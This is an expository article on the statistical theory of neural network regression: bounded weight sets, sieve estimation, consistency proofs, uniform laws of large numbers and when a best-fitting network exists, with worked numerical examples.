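# Bounding the weights of a neural network as the sample grows: compact parameter sets, sieves and consistency proofs

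## Fitting a function with a neural network, and why the fit must be restricted

A neural network is a formula that turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Fitting a network means choosing the weights so that its outputs come close to observed data. The estimate is consistent if the fitted function converges to the true relationship behind the data as the number of observations grows without end. The econometrician Halbert White proved consistency for certain neural network estimates around 1990, and other researchers have since proved it in many other settings.

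Many of these proofs assume that the weights lie in a closed, bounded set that expands as the sample grows. Networks in everyday use rarely have such a limit, but some restriction is necessary because a large enough unrestricted network can fit the errors in the data along with the signal.

### The regression model and the network

In regression there are $n$ observations. Each consists of an input $x_i$, which is a list of $d$ numbers, and a response

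$$y_i = f_0(x_i) + \varepsilon_i .$$

Here $f_0$ is the unknown true function, and the noise terms $\varepsilon_i$ are independent with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. Some authors treat the inputs as fixed in advance and others as random draws from a distribution. In both cases, $\|f-f_0\|^2$ denotes the squared distance between a candidate $f$ and the truth. With fixed inputs, it is the average of $(f(x_i)-f_0(x_i))^2$ over the sample points. With random inputs, it is the expected value of $(f(X)-f_0(X))^2$ at a new input $X$.

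The usual penalty for a wrong prediction is the squared loss, $(y-f(x))^2$. Its expected value on a fresh observation is the risk, $R(f)$. Substituting $f_0(X)+\varepsilon$ for the response and expanding the square gives three terms, and the cross term vanishes because the noise has mean zero whatever the input. What remains is

$$R(f) = \tau^2 + \|f-f_0\|^2 .$$

Hamers and Kohler (2006), in *Nonasymptotic bounds on the L2 error of neural network regression estimates*, start from a general form of this identity. Every function has a risk of at least $\tau^2$, and the excess is its squared distance from the true function $f_0$, so minimising the risk would give $f_0$.

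Nobody can compute the risk, since it depends on the unknown distribution of the data. Empirical risk minimisation replaces it with the average loss on the sample,

$$R_n(f) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i-f(x_i))^2 ,$$

and selects the function $\hat f$ with the smallest value of $R_n$ in some chosen class $\mathcal F$.

In the best-studied case the class consists of networks with one hidden layer:

$$f(x)=\alpha_0+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\sigma(\gamma_j^\top x+\gamma_{0,j}), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

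Each of the $k$ hidden neurons forms a weighted sum of the $d$ inputs, adds a constant, and applies the S-shaped sigmoid function $\sigma$ to the result. The numbers inside the neurons ($\gamma_j$ and $\gamma_{0,j}$) are the inner weights, and the coefficients that combine the neurons' outputs ($\alpha_0,\dots,\alpha_k$) are the outer weights. The network has $k(d+2)+1$ weights in total, or 241 for 20 neurons and 10 inputs. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved in 1989 that such networks can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on a closed, bounded region, given enough neurons.

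Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Asymptotic Properties of Neural Network Sieve Estimators*, restrict the weights with two numbers, $V$ and $M$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}|\alpha_j|\le V, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{d}|\gamma_{i,j}|\le M \ \text{ for every neuron } j .$$

The first limit applies to the outer weights jointly, the second to each neuron's inner weights separately. The sigmoid takes values between 0 and 1, so the network's output never exceeds $V$ in absolute value. The weights that satisfy both limits form a compact set, which for a finite list of numbers means closed and bounded. The set is bounded because every outer weight lies between $-V$ and $V$ and every inner weight between $-M$ and $M$. It is closed because a sequence of weights that satisfies the limits cannot converge to weights that violate them. For deeper networks, *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues,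 2026) uses a simpler variant that caps every weight at the same absolute value, so the permitted weights fill a cube.

Consistency means that, for every positive number $\delta$, the probability that $\|\hat f-f_0\|$ exceeds $\delta$ tends to zero as $n$ tends to infinity.

### Two sources of error

Let $f^*$ be the function in $\mathcal F$ with the lowest risk. (If there is no such function, one that comes arbitrarily close will do.) Adding and subtracting its risk splits the total error in two:

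$$\|\hat f-f_0\|^2 = \underbrace{R(\hat f)-R(f^*)}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{\|f^*-f_0\|^2}_{\text{approximation error}} .$$

The approximation error would remain even with unlimited data, because the class may contain nothing closer to the truth than $f^*$. The estimation error arises because another function in the class may fit a finite sample better than $f^*$ does. Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, makes the same division using distances instead of risks. By the triangle inequality, the distance from $\hat f$ to the truth is at most the distance from $\hat f$ to $f^*$ plus the distance from $f^*$ to the truth.

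To control the estimation error, one inserts the sample averages:

$$R(\hat f)-R(f^*) = [R(\hat f)-R_n(\hat f)]+[R_n(\hat f)-R_n(f^*)]+[R_n(f^*)-R(f^*)] .$$

The middle bracket is zero or negative, since $\hat f$ has the smallest average loss in the class. Each of the other two is at most the largest gap between sample average and risk anywhere in the class. This gives the bound that Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, derive for general losses:

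$$\|\hat f-f_0\|^2 \le 2\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}|R_n(f)-R(f)| + \inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\|f-f_0\|^2 .$$

The ordinary law of large numbers is enough for $f^*$, which does not depend on the data, but not for $\hat f$. The fitting procedure picks $\hat f$ because its average loss on the data is low, so that average tends to understate its risk. Although only $\hat f$ and $f^*$ matter, bounding the supremum over the whole class gives a guarantee that covers $\hat f$ whichever function it turns out to be.

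Enlarging the class cannot raise the approximation term, which is a minimum over the class, or lower the estimation term, which is a maximum over it. One can enlarge a network class by adding neurons, by raising $V$ or by raising $M$. In Barron's bound for smooth targets, the approximation term shrinks in proportion to $1/k$, while the estimation term grows in proportion to $k$ at a given sample size. If the class is fixed, the approximation error remains however large the sample is, unless the class contains the true function, so the proofs let the class grow with the sample.

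These are upper bounds, but as Petersen and Zech point out, a large upper bound does not prove that a large network must do badly. Showing that requires an example in which such a network fails.

### A network that fits the noise

If the $n$ inputs are distinct, a network with at least $n-1$ hidden neurons and unrestricted weights can pass through every observation. Petersen and Zech prove that $k$ hidden neurons can match any responses at $k+1$ distinct inputs, for a broad family of activation functions $\sigma$ that includes the sigmoid and excludes polynomials.

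The proof builds a square matrix with one row for each observation. Its first column consists of ones, and each further column lists one neuron's outputs at the $n$ inputs. The outer weights must solve a system of $n$ linear equations, which has a solution for any responses if the columns are linearly independent. One can choose inner weights that make the columns independent, one neuron at a time. Suppose that at some step every possible neuron gave a column that depended on the earlier ones. Then the outputs of all networks at these inputs, however wide the networks, would lie in one subspace of dimension less than $n$, and no network could approximate responses far from that subspace. That contradicts the theorem of Hornik, Stinchcombe and White.

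A network that passes through every observation has an average loss of zero, so it is an empirical risk minimiser. At each sample point $\hat f(x_i)=y_i=f_0(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$, and therefore

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\hat f(x_i)-f_0(x_i)\big)^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i^2\;\longrightarrow\;\tau^2 .$$

The limit follows from the law of large numbers. If the noise has standard deviation 0.5, the network's mean squared distance from the truth at the sample points converges to 0.25, and it stays near 0.25 even with a million observations. On the same data, the true function $f_0$ has an average loss of $\frac1n\sum\varepsilon_i^2$, while the network that fits the noise exactly has a loss of zero, so empirical risk minimisation selects that network over $f_0$.

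Away from the sample points the data leave the fit undetermined. With one more neuron, Petersen and Zech note, for any new input and any value one cares to name there is a network with zero loss that takes that value there. (Particular interpolating fits can still predict well at new inputs, but zero loss does not single them out.)

Deeper networks need far fewer neurons than observations. Madden (2024), in *Interpolation with deep neural networks with non-polynomial activations*, shows that, up to additive constants, $\sqrt{2n}$ neurons are necessary and $2\sqrt{2n}$ are sufficient for a network with a single output to pass through $n$ generic observations. For 10,000 observations, that is roughly 141 and 283 neurons.

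The example requires the inputs to differ. When the same input recurs with different responses, no function can match them all, and the best fit takes their average, which reduces the noise. Hamers and Kohler study inputs with only $m$ possible values and responses between $-L$ and $L$, where $L\ge1$. A network with $m-1$ neurons can fit any values at these inputs, yet its expected squared error is at most $(4L^2/e+2L^2)\,m/n$ once its outputs are cut off at $\pm L$. With $L=1$, 50 possible inputs and 10,000 observations, this bound is about 0.017. The harm from flexibility therefore depends on the number of distinct inputs relative to the sample size. When inputs vary continuously, every observation has a new input, so the averaging has to come from restricting the class of functions.

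Limiting the weights provides such a restriction even when the network has very many neurons. The slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4, so with one input variable the slope of the whole network is at most $VM/4$. Suppose there are $n$ inputs spaced $1/n$ apart, the true function is zero, and the noise is $+1$ or $-1$, decided by a coin toss. Unless every toss is the same, some neighbouring responses differ by 2, and a curve through both must have a slope of at least $2n$ somewhere between them. Passing through all the data therefore requires $VM\ge 8n$, which is 800 for 100 observations and 80,000 for 10,000. If $VM$ grows more slowly than $n$, a network of any width will eventually be unable to fit all the noise exactly. This does not establish consistency, because a fit that misses every observation can still be far from the true function.

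### Why the theory follows the function and not the weights

In general there are no "true weights" for the fitted weights to converge to, because different weights can give the same function. Shen and colleagues give an example, which they credit to Fukumizu, in which the truth is a single neuron and the fitted network has two. Let $f_0(x)=3\sigma(2x)$. The two-neuron network reproduces $f_0$ if the first neuron is correct and the second has outer weight zero, whatever the second neuron's inner weights are. It also reproduces $f_0$ if both neurons have inner weight 2 and the outer weights add up to 3, such as 1 and 2, 10 and $-7$, or 1003 and $-1000$.

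Bounding the weights does not solve this problem. With $V=5$, the bound excludes the last two pairs but leaves infinitely many others. The problem also arises without superfluous neurons, since reordering 20 different neurons gives about $2.4\times10^{18}$ weight vectors for the same function.

Shen and colleagues cite a 1981 theorem of Wu that gives a necessary condition for least squares to recover parameters consistently, provided that the noise distribution has finite Fisher information (a regularity condition). For any two different parameter vectors, the squared differences between their functions, summed over the inputs, must grow to infinity. If two weight vectors give the same function, the sum is zero at every sample size, so least squares cannot consistently recover the weights. One can sometimes recover a network's weights from its function, up to trivial changes such as reordering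 neurons, but only under extra conditions. *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019) uses one called "no clones", which rules out duplicate neurons. Such results also assume that the function is known exactly, while a statistician has only a finite number of noisy observations of it.

The function does not have this ambiguity. The identity for the risk implies that $f_0$ is the only minimiser, apart from changes at inputs that have probability zero. Consistency theorems therefore measure the distance between functions, and the weights are used to describe the class.

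### Provable and computable are different things

Restricting the weights makes it possible to prove that a minimiser exists and to bound its distance from the truth. The minimiser can still be hard to find, because the average loss is not a convex function of the weights and a search that moves downhill can stop at a local minimum. Although their theorems concern the global minimum, Hamers and Kohler state that minimising the empirical risk over sets of neural networks is usually impossible in applications, and that the standard training method is not guaranteed to reach the global minimum.

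Jiao and colleagues account for the gap with a third term, the optimisation error, which is the average loss of the trained network minus the lowest average loss in the class. It adds directly to the bound on the total error. Classical analyses set it to zero and do not specify how to compute the minimiser. Shen and colleagues relax this slightly by allowing a fit whose average loss exceeds the minimum by an amount that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. That covers a search that stops a little early, but not one that gets stuck at a poor local minimum. Some proofs do include the training algorithm, and Jiao and colleagues review several for networks built as sums of separate subnetworks. Those they review need assumptions about the architecture and the starting weights that a bound on the weights does not supply.

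## The method of sieves: function classes that grow with the sample

The method of sieves is a general technique in which the function class depends on the sample size, starting small and growing as data accumulate.

Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of all functions that might be the truth, such as the continuous functions on a closed, bounded region. A sieve is a sequence of classes

$$\mathcal F_1\subseteq\mathcal F_2\subseteq\cdots\subseteq\mathcal F$$

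whose union is dense in $\mathcal F$. This means that for every $f$ in $\mathcal F$ one can pick a function $g_n$ from each $\mathcal F_n$ so that $\|g_n-f\|$ tends to zero. With $n$ observations, the sieve estimate is a function $\hat f_n$ in $\mathcal F_n$ with

$$R_n(\hat f_n)\le\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_n}R_n(f)+\eta_n ,$$

where the tolerance $\eta_n$ is zero for an exact minimiser and otherwise shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Popular sieves are also compact, as Chen (2007), in *Large Sample Sieve Estimation of Semi-Nonparametric Models*, notes.

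On a closed interval, the polynomials of degree at most $n$ form a sieve for the continuous functions. Networks with one hidden layer also form a sieve if the number of neurons $k$ and the bounds $V$ and $M$ all increase without limit. These network classes are nested because adding neurons with outer weight zero makes a network larger without changing the function it computes.

Ulf Grenander named sieves in his 1981 book *Abstract Inference*. The method arose in pattern theory, the study of regular structures in natural and man-made phenomena. In *Aspects of Pattern Theory*, Grenander and McClure explain that inferring the structure behind an observed pattern raised new problems of nonparametric inference, where the unknown is a whole function rather than a short list of numbers. Many standard methods fit the definition of a sieve, including regression on polynomials or splines. Chen notes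 that some results about sieves appear in papers that never use the word.

### Maximum likelihood and the width of a spike

An early example is probability density estimation. Given independent observations $x_1,\dots,x_n$, maximum likelihood selects the density $p$ with the largest average of $\log p(x_i)$, which is empirical risk minimisation with the loss $-\log p(x)$. Geman and Hwang (1982), in *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation by the Method of Sieves*, observe that if every density is allowed, no density maximises the likelihood.

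To see why, centre a normal curve of standard deviation $h$ on each observation and average the curves:

$$p_h(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{1}{h\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(x-x_i)^2/2h^2}.$$

At each observation, the curve centred there contributes $1/(nh\sqrt{2\pi})$, which grows without limit as $h$ shrinks. With 100 observations and $h=10^{-6}$, the average log-likelihood is at least 8.29. If the data come from a standard normal distribution, the true density averages only about $-1.42$. Yet $p_h$ is a terrible estimate, because it puts more than 99% of its probability within $3h$ of the observations, on intervals with a combined length of at most 0.0006.

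Geman and Hwang maximise the likelihood over a restricted set of densities and relax the restriction as the sample grows. Here one can set a lower limit $h_n$ on the width of the curves. The class then consists of all mixtures of normal curves with standard deviation $h_n$, with any centres and weights. (Wider curves are included, since a wide normal curve is itself a mixture of narrower ones.) No density in the class exceeds $1/(h_n\sqrt{2\pi})$, or about 4 if $h_n=0.1$, so the likelihood can no longer grow without limit. As $h_n$ tends to zero, the classes come arbitrarily close to every density, because smoothing a density with a very narrow curve hardly changes it.

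Consistency requires the limit $h_n$ to fall slowly enough that many observations lie under each curve. Suppose there are 1,000 observations drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and $h_n=1/n^2$, or one millionth. Typical neighbours are about 0.001 apart, a thousand times the width of a curve, so the estimate is again little more than a row of spikes, which together cover a length of about 0.006. With more data that length shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and the estimate never approaches the true density.

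The restriction applies only to the range of the width. The mixing weights remain free, so the class has infinitely many dimensions. Walter and Blum (1984), in *A Simple Solution to a Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation Problem*, use a similar sieve with a double exponential curve instead of the normal one. They show that it includes two other approaches to the problem, and they give the estimate in closed form for certain values of the sieve parameter. The bound $M$ has a similar effect in a network. With one input, a neuron with inner weight $\gamma$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over a distance of about $4.4/|\gamma|$, so capping $|\gamma|$ sets a minimum width for the rise.

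### The general consistency theorem

Geman and Hwang proved consistency for maximum likelihood with independent observations. In 1991 Halbert White and Jeffrey Wooldridge extended the result to other criteria and to observations that are dependent or differ in distribution, and it is their theorem that Shen and colleagues apply to networks. Adapted to the regression notation, with the uniform law stated in the form that the proof uses, it has four premises:

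- Compactness: each class $\mathcal F_n$ is compact, and $R_n$ is continuous on it. (For a class of functions, compact means closed and, for any given radius, coverable by finitely many balls of that radius.)
- Density: the union of the classes is dense in $\mathcal F$, which contains the true function $f_0$, and the risk $R$ is continuous at $f_0$.
- Uniform law of large numbers: the largest gap between sample average and risk, $\Delta_n=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F_n}|R_n(f)-R(f)|$, converges to zero in probability.
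- Separation: for every $\delta>0$, the functions in $\mathcal F$ at a distance of at least $\delta$ from $f_0$ have a risk of at least $R(f_0)+c(\delta)$, for some $c(\delta)>0$.

The conclusion is that $\hat f_n$ is consistent. The proof takes four steps, and each uses one of the premises.

1. By compactness, $R_n$ attains its minimum over $\mathcal F_n$, so $\hat f_n$ exists.

2. By density, there are functions $g_n$ in $\mathcal F_n$ that converge to $f_0$. The true function may lie outside $\mathcal F_n$, so $g_n$ stands in for it in the comparison. Since $\hat f_n$ minimises the average loss over a class that contains $g_n$, we have $R_n(\hat f_n)\le R_n(g_n)$.

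3. As in the earlier bound on the total error, replacing a sample average by a risk costs at most $\Delta_n$, here once for $\hat f_n$ and once for $g_n$. Hence

$$R(\hat f_n)-R(f_0)\le 2\Delta_n+[R(g_n)-R(f_0)] .$$

Both terms on the right tend to zero, and the bracketed term does so because $R$ is continuous at $f_0$. The risk of the estimate therefore converges to the lowest possible risk.

4. Separation turns this into a statement about distance. If $\hat f_n$ is at least $\delta$ away from $f_0$, the left side is at least $c(\delta)$. Hence

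$$P\big(\|\hat f_n-f_0\|\ge\delta\big)\le P\big(2\Delta_n+R(g_n)-R(f_0)\ge c(\delta)\big)\longrightarrow0 .$$

For an approximate minimiser, one adds $\eta_n$ to the error.

With squared loss the separation premise holds automatically, because the excess risk is the squared distance and $c(\delta)=\delta^2$. To guarantee a distance below 0.1, for example, the total error in risk must stay below 0.01. If $g_n$ accounts for 0.004 of that, a $\Delta_n$ below 0.003 is enough.

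Compactness has only a small direct role in this proof. Any class, compact or not, contains a function whose average loss is within $\eta_n$ of the infimum, and the remaining steps work just as well for that function. Compactness mainly helps by making the uniform law relatively easy to verify, as Chen remarks, while over the full set $\mathcal F$ the law may fail. If the classes are linear and the loss is convex, as in least squares on polynomials, Chen's survey allows unrestricted coefficients, so the classes need not be compact. Networks with adjustable inner weights meet neither condition, since the sum of two networks with $k$ neurons generally needs $2k$ neurons and the loss is not convex in the weights.

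Separation depends on how distance is measured. Suppose the inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$ and distance is the largest error at any input. Adding to $f_0$ a triangular bump of height 1 and width $w$ raises the risk by only $w/3$, yet the largest error is 1 however small $w$ is. The separation premise therefore fails for this stricter distance, and the theorem does not apply. Chen proves a more general version in which the separation may shrink as the classes grow, if the other errors shrink faster. The limit on the weights helps because it limits the slope. If the difference between $f$ and $f_0$ reaches $\delta$ somewhere and its slope is at most $L$, where $L\ge2\delta$, the excess risk is at least $\delta^3/(3L)$. With one input, a network's slope is at most $VM/4$, so for a fixed $\delta$ and a smooth target the separation shrinks no faster than about $1/(VM)$.

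### The uniform law must hold for the growing classes

The most demanding premise is the uniform law, because $\Delta_n$ can vanish over a fixed class without vanishing over a class that expands with $n$. Chen lists convergence over fixed classes and over expanding classes as separate conditions, but treats the second as a consequence of the first when separation holds. That is correct only if the classes grow slowly enough.

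If each class in a fixed list $\mathcal G_1\subseteq\mathcal G_2\subseteq\cdots$ satisfies the uniform law by itself, the law also holds over classes that grow slowly enough with $n$. For every $j$ there is a sample size $N_j$ beyond which the largest gap over $\mathcal G_j$ exceeds $1/j$ with probability at most $1/j$. It is therefore enough to wait until $n$ has passed $N_j$ before moving to $\mathcal G_j$.

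If the bounds grow too fast, the estimate can be inconsistent. Suppose the network has $n-1$ neurons and the inputs are fixed and distinct. For every $n$, there are finite bounds $V$ and $M$ large enough that, with probability at least $1-1/n$, some permitted network passes through all $n$ observations. With these bounds, each class is compact, the union of the classes is dense, and every fixed class satisfies the uniform law. But the fit still reproduces the noise, as it would without any bound, and so is not consistent.

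### Fixed, absent and growing bounds

Suppose first that $V$ stays fixed while the number of neurons and $M$ increase. The outputs remain bounded, which makes the uniform law easier to prove, but the union of the classes is no longer dense in the continuous functions. Shen and colleagues note that it is dense only in a subset of them that satisfies a smoothness condition.

The resulting bias can be large. Let $V=5$ and let the target be $f_0(x)=\sin(20\pi x)$, which completes ten full waves between 0 and 1. The target stays between -1 and 1, a range the network can cover, but its total movement up and down is 40. The network's total movement is at most 5, because each neuron only rises or only falls, by at most the absolute value of its outer weight.

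One can bound the error from below by multiplying functions by the sine and integrating. For a single step from 0 to 1 at any point $t$, the integral is at most $1/(10\pi)$ in absolute value. A neuron is a constant plus a blend of such steps, and constants integrate to zero, so the integral for the whole network $f$ is at most $V/(10\pi)$, or 0.159. For the target itself the integral is 0.5. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives, for uniformly distributed inputs,

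$$\|f-f_0\|^2\ge\frac{(0.5-0.159)^2}{0.5}\approx0.23 .$$

Predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 0.5. The network's error cannot fall below 0.23, however many neurons or observations are used, although with $V=40$ the network could approximate the target arbitrarily well. A fixed bound is harmless if one knows in advance that the target function satisfies it, but one rarely knows this.

Removing the limits on the weights altogether restores density and destroys the uniform law, even for a network with one neuron. Let $f=\alpha u$, where $u$ is the neuron's output, and let the inputs be random. The difference $R_n(f)-R(f)$ contains the term

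$$\alpha^2\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n u(x_i)^2-\mathbb E\,u(X)^2\Big).$$

Unless the bracket is exactly zero, the term grows without limit as $\alpha$ increases, so $\Delta_n$ is infinite at every sample size. The proof then fails, but the estimate may still be consistent. Ordinary linear regression with an unrestricted slope has the same problem, and a different argument shows that it is consistent. With $n-1$ unrestricted neurons, however, the estimate itself fails at the sample points. In the published 2023 version of their paper, Shen and colleagues adopt the bound "for theoretical simplification" and point to newer results on deep networks that do not use one.

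If $V$ and $M$ grow with the sample, each class is still compact and the bias disappears in the limit. In the example, the bound eventually passes 40 and no longer excludes close approximations to the sine. The growth must also be slow enough for the uniform law to hold, which limits both the number of neurons and the size of the weights.

### Which bound to use

The theorem does not determine what $V$ should be for a sample of 10,000 observations. If $V_n=\log n$ satisfies the premises, then so do $1000\log n$ and $(\log n)/1000$, provided the number of neurons grows slowly enough. At this sample size the three rules give about 9.2, 9,210 and 0.009. The argument with the sample sizes $N_j$ does not help in practice either, because $N_j$ depends on the unknown distribution of the data.

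Rules that all lead to consistency can still differ enormously. For the sine with ten waves, $V_n=\log n$ does not reach 40 until $n$ is about $2.4\times10^{17}$, whereas $V_n=n^{1/4}$ reaches it at 2.56 million. Consistency means that the error tends to zero as $n$ grows, but the estimate can still be useless at every sample size anyone will ever have. Rates of convergence narrow the choice, but they usually don't determine the constant, and in practice one has to use the data to choose the bound.

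One way is to replace the limit by a penalty and minimise

$$R_n(f)+\lambda\,\mathrm{pen}(f),$$

where $\mathrm{pen}(f)$ measures the size of the weights or the roughness of the function. Chen notes that if the loss and the penalty are both convex, this is equivalent to minimising the loss subject to $\mathrm{pen}(f)\le b$, for a suitable $\lambda$. That $\lambda$ depends on the data, however. Suppose one estimates a mean $a$ by minimising $(\bar y-a)^2$ subject to $|a|\le2$, where $\bar y$ is the sample average. If $\bar y=3$, the estimate is 2, and the penalty $\lambda|a|$ gives the same answer with $\lambda=2$. If $\bar y=5$, the estimate is still 2, but the matching $\lambda$ is 6. A sieve fixes the limit before seeing the data and a penalty fixes the price of exceeding it, so the size of the fitted weights varies from sample to sample.

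For networks the equivalence holds in one direction only. A penalised fit always minimises the loss among functions whose penalty is no larger than its own, since any such function with a lower loss would also have a lower penalised loss. Without convexity, however, some constrained fits do not correspond to any $\lambda$. A penalty also implies a bound, because the fitted network's penalised loss cannot exceed that of the network with all weights zero, which is the mean squared response. For example, if the penalty is the sum of the absolute outer weights, a mean squared response of 4 and $\lambda=0.01$ imply that the sum cannot exceed 400. Letting $\lambda$ fall with $n$ thus resembles letting $V$ rise, and Shen and colleagues relate their bound to penalties of this type.

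Chen uses a simulation with splines and polynomials, not networks, to illustrate how much the choice can matter. The theoretical sieve limits the curvature of two unknown functions to an unspecified constant times $\log n$, and the computation uses penalties. Over 400 simulated samples of 1,000 observations, the estimates of a coefficient and of one function were not sensitive to the penalties. The other function was harder to recover because its input was correlated with the noise. When that correlation was strong, weakening the penalty increased the variance and left the bias about the same.

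Structural risk minimisation, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed in the 1970s, uses the data to select the function class. The statistician fits the best function in each of several nested classes, adds a penalty for the complexity of the class, and keeps the fit with the lowest total. Suppose the classes have $V=5$, 20 and 80, their lowest average losses are 0.40, 0.26 and 0.25, and the penalties are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.16. The totals are 0.42, 0.30 and 0.41, so the method selects $V=20$. On another sample of the same size it might select 5 or 80, while a sieve would use the same $V$ for both samples.

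The consistency theorem still covers this procedure if the largest candidate class is $\mathcal F_n$ and its penalty tends to zero. The selected fit's average loss plus penalty is no higher than that of the best fit in $\mathcal F_n$, so its average loss exceeds the minimum over $\mathcal F_n$ by at most the penalty on $\mathcal F_n$. The selected fit is therefore an approximate sieve estimate with that penalty as the tolerance $\eta_n$. If there is no largest class, the penalties must restrict the fit, and the proof must control the gap between sample average and risk in all the classes at once.

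## Compactness: when a best-fitting network exists

The proof of the consistency theorem starts from a minimizer of the average loss $R_n$ over the class $\mathcal F_n$. A minimizer always exists when the weights are bounded, but often doesn't when they are unbounded, sometimes even with only two or three observations.

### From bounded weights to a minimiser

Shen and colleagues prove that a best-fitting network exists among sigmoid networks with one hidden layer. If every input coordinate lies between $-1$ and $1$, the proof has five steps.

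1. Because the permitted weights form a compact set, every sequence of them has a subsequence that converges to permitted weights.

2. The function depends continuously on the weights. The sigmoid lies between 0 and 1 and has a slope of at most 1/4, so replacing the weights $(\alpha,\gamma)$ by $(\alpha',\gamma')$ changes the output at any input by at most
$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}|\alpha_j-\alpha_j'|+\frac V4\max_{j}\sum_{i=0}^{d}|\gamma_{i,j}-\gamma_{i,j}'| .$$
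With 20 neurons, 10 inputs and $V=5$, moving all 241 weights by 0.001 changes the output by at most 0.035.

3. The class of functions is therefore compact. Given any sequence of functions in the class, choose weights for each one and extract a convergent subsequence of weights. The corresponding functions converge too, and their limit is in the class.

4. The average loss attains its minimum. Take functions in the class whose losses approach the infimum. A subsequence converges to some $\hat f$ in the class, and by continuity the loss of $\hat f$ equals the infimum.

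5. One can choose the minimiser measurably, which means that events such as "$\|\hat f-f_0\|$ exceeds $\delta$" have well-defined probabilities. This needs an argument because several functions may tie for the lowest loss, and an arbitrary choice among them for each data set could produce an $\hat f$ without this property.

For the last step, Shen and colleagues cite a theorem of White and Wooldridge that requires a compact class and a loss that is measurable in the data and lower semicontinuous in the function. Lower semicontinuity is weaker than continuity because it allows the loss to drop suddenly at a limit, but not to jump up. Squared loss meets this condition because it is continuous.

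In *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018) prove the compactness step for networks of any depth with any continuous activation function, not just sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, provided that a single constant bounds all the weights.

### Losses that fall forever

Consider fitting the value 0 at $x=-1$ and the value 1 at $x=1$ with the single neuron $\sigma(wx)$. Both errors equal $1/(1+e^w)$, so the sum of squared errors is

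$$\frac{2}{(1+e^{w})^2}.$$

This falls as $w$ increases and never reaches its infimum of zero. If $w$ can be at most 5, the minimum is about 0.00009, at $w=5$.

Here a minimiser exists only because the weight is bounded, and the bound also determines which function it is. A bound of 5 gives $\sigma(5x)$ and a bound of 10 gives $\sigma(10x)$. These functions differ by less than 0.007 at the observations, but at $x=0.1$ they predict 0.62 and 0.73.

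With a free outer weight and a constant, the neuron could fit both points exactly, but a third observation can bring the problem back. In *Best k-layer neural network approximations*, Lim, Michałek and Qi (2019) fit one tanh neuron to the inputs 0, 1 and 2 with responses 0, 2 and 1. A sigmoid neuron gives the same functions, since tanh is a rescaled sigmoid. The fitted curve always rises, always falls or is constant. The best values for a curve that never falls are 0, 1.5 and 1.5, with a sum of squared errors of 0.5, and curves that never rise do worse.

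A network can approach these values by making its step between 0 and 1 steeper and steeper. For instance, $1.5\,\sigma(w(x-\tfrac12))$ has an error of 0.5102 at $w=10$ and 0.5001 at $w=20$. It cannot reach these values, because a sigmoid that rises between 0 and 1 also rises between 1 and 2. Lim and colleagues show that the same failure occurs for all responses sufficiently close to these three, so a little noise does not remove it. One neuron has no best fit to three observations whenever the middle response is the highest or the lowest, which happens in two samples out of three if the responses are pure noise.

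In these examples the inner weight diverges. The outer weights can diverge as well, while the inner weights stay small. Take two neurons with nearly equal inner weights and subtract one from the other:

$$f_h(x)=\frac{\sigma(x+h)-\sigma(x)}{h}.$$

The outer weights, $1/h$ and $-1/h$, go to plus and minus infinity as $h$ tends to zero, while $f_h$ converges to the derivative $\sigma'(x)=\sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))$. The error is at most $0.05h$ at every input, so outer weights of $\pm100$ give an error below 0.0005.

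No sigmoid network of finite width equals $\sigma'$, even on a short interval. If one did, the two would also agree at complex inputs, because both are analytic. But near $i\pi$, $\sigma'$ grows like one over the squared distance to that point, while a finite sum of sigmoid neurons grows no faster than one over the distance near any point. So if the true function is $\sigma'$, two-neuron networks come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible risk, but none attains it. Under a bound $V$, taking $h=2/V$ leaves an error of at most $0.1/V$.

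Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, describe the same mechanism with several inputs. Two neurons merge while their outer weights diverge, and together they approach

$$c\,\sigma(w\cdot x)+(v\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w\cdot x),$$

where $c$ is a number and $v$ and $w$ are lists of weights. Gradient-based training often followed such paths in their regression experiments.

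Even a parabola causes the problem. For a suitable constant $b$ (about $-1.32$),

$$\frac{\sigma(b+hx)+\sigma(b-hx)-2\sigma(b)}{h^2\sigma''(b)}\;\longrightarrow\;x^2$$

as $h$ tends to zero. With $h=0.1$ the two neurons have outer weights of about 1,040 each, and the error between $-1$ and 1 is about 0.0008. Halving $h$ makes the weights four times as large and the error four times as small.

Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025), in *SAD Neural Networks*, prove a general version for polynomials of degree $p\ge2$ in $d$ variables, without noise. It covers the sigmoid, tanh and several newer smooth activation functions, including GELU. Given enough observations at generic inputs, no choice of weights brings the loss to zero. But the infimum of the loss is zero if a network with one hidden layer and one output has at least $\binom{p+d}{d}-d$ neurons, which is 2 for a quadratic in one variable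 and 56 for a quadratic in ten. Kranz and colleagues also prove that continuous-time gradient descent sends the weights to infinity if it starts from a low enough loss.

A larger network can restore the minimum for a given sample, since $n-1$ neurons can reach zero loss when the inputs are distinct. The problem therefore arises when the network is small relative to the sample, as networks in a sieve are supposed to be.

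### Which unrestricted networks have a best fit

In all these cases a sequence of networks converges to something that is not a network of the same size, so the class is not closed. Petersen and colleagues prove that if distance is an average over continuously distributed inputs, networks of a fixed size do not form a closed class for any activation function in common use. For example, as $w$ grows, $\sigma(wx)$ approaches a function with a jump, which a continuous network cannot represent.

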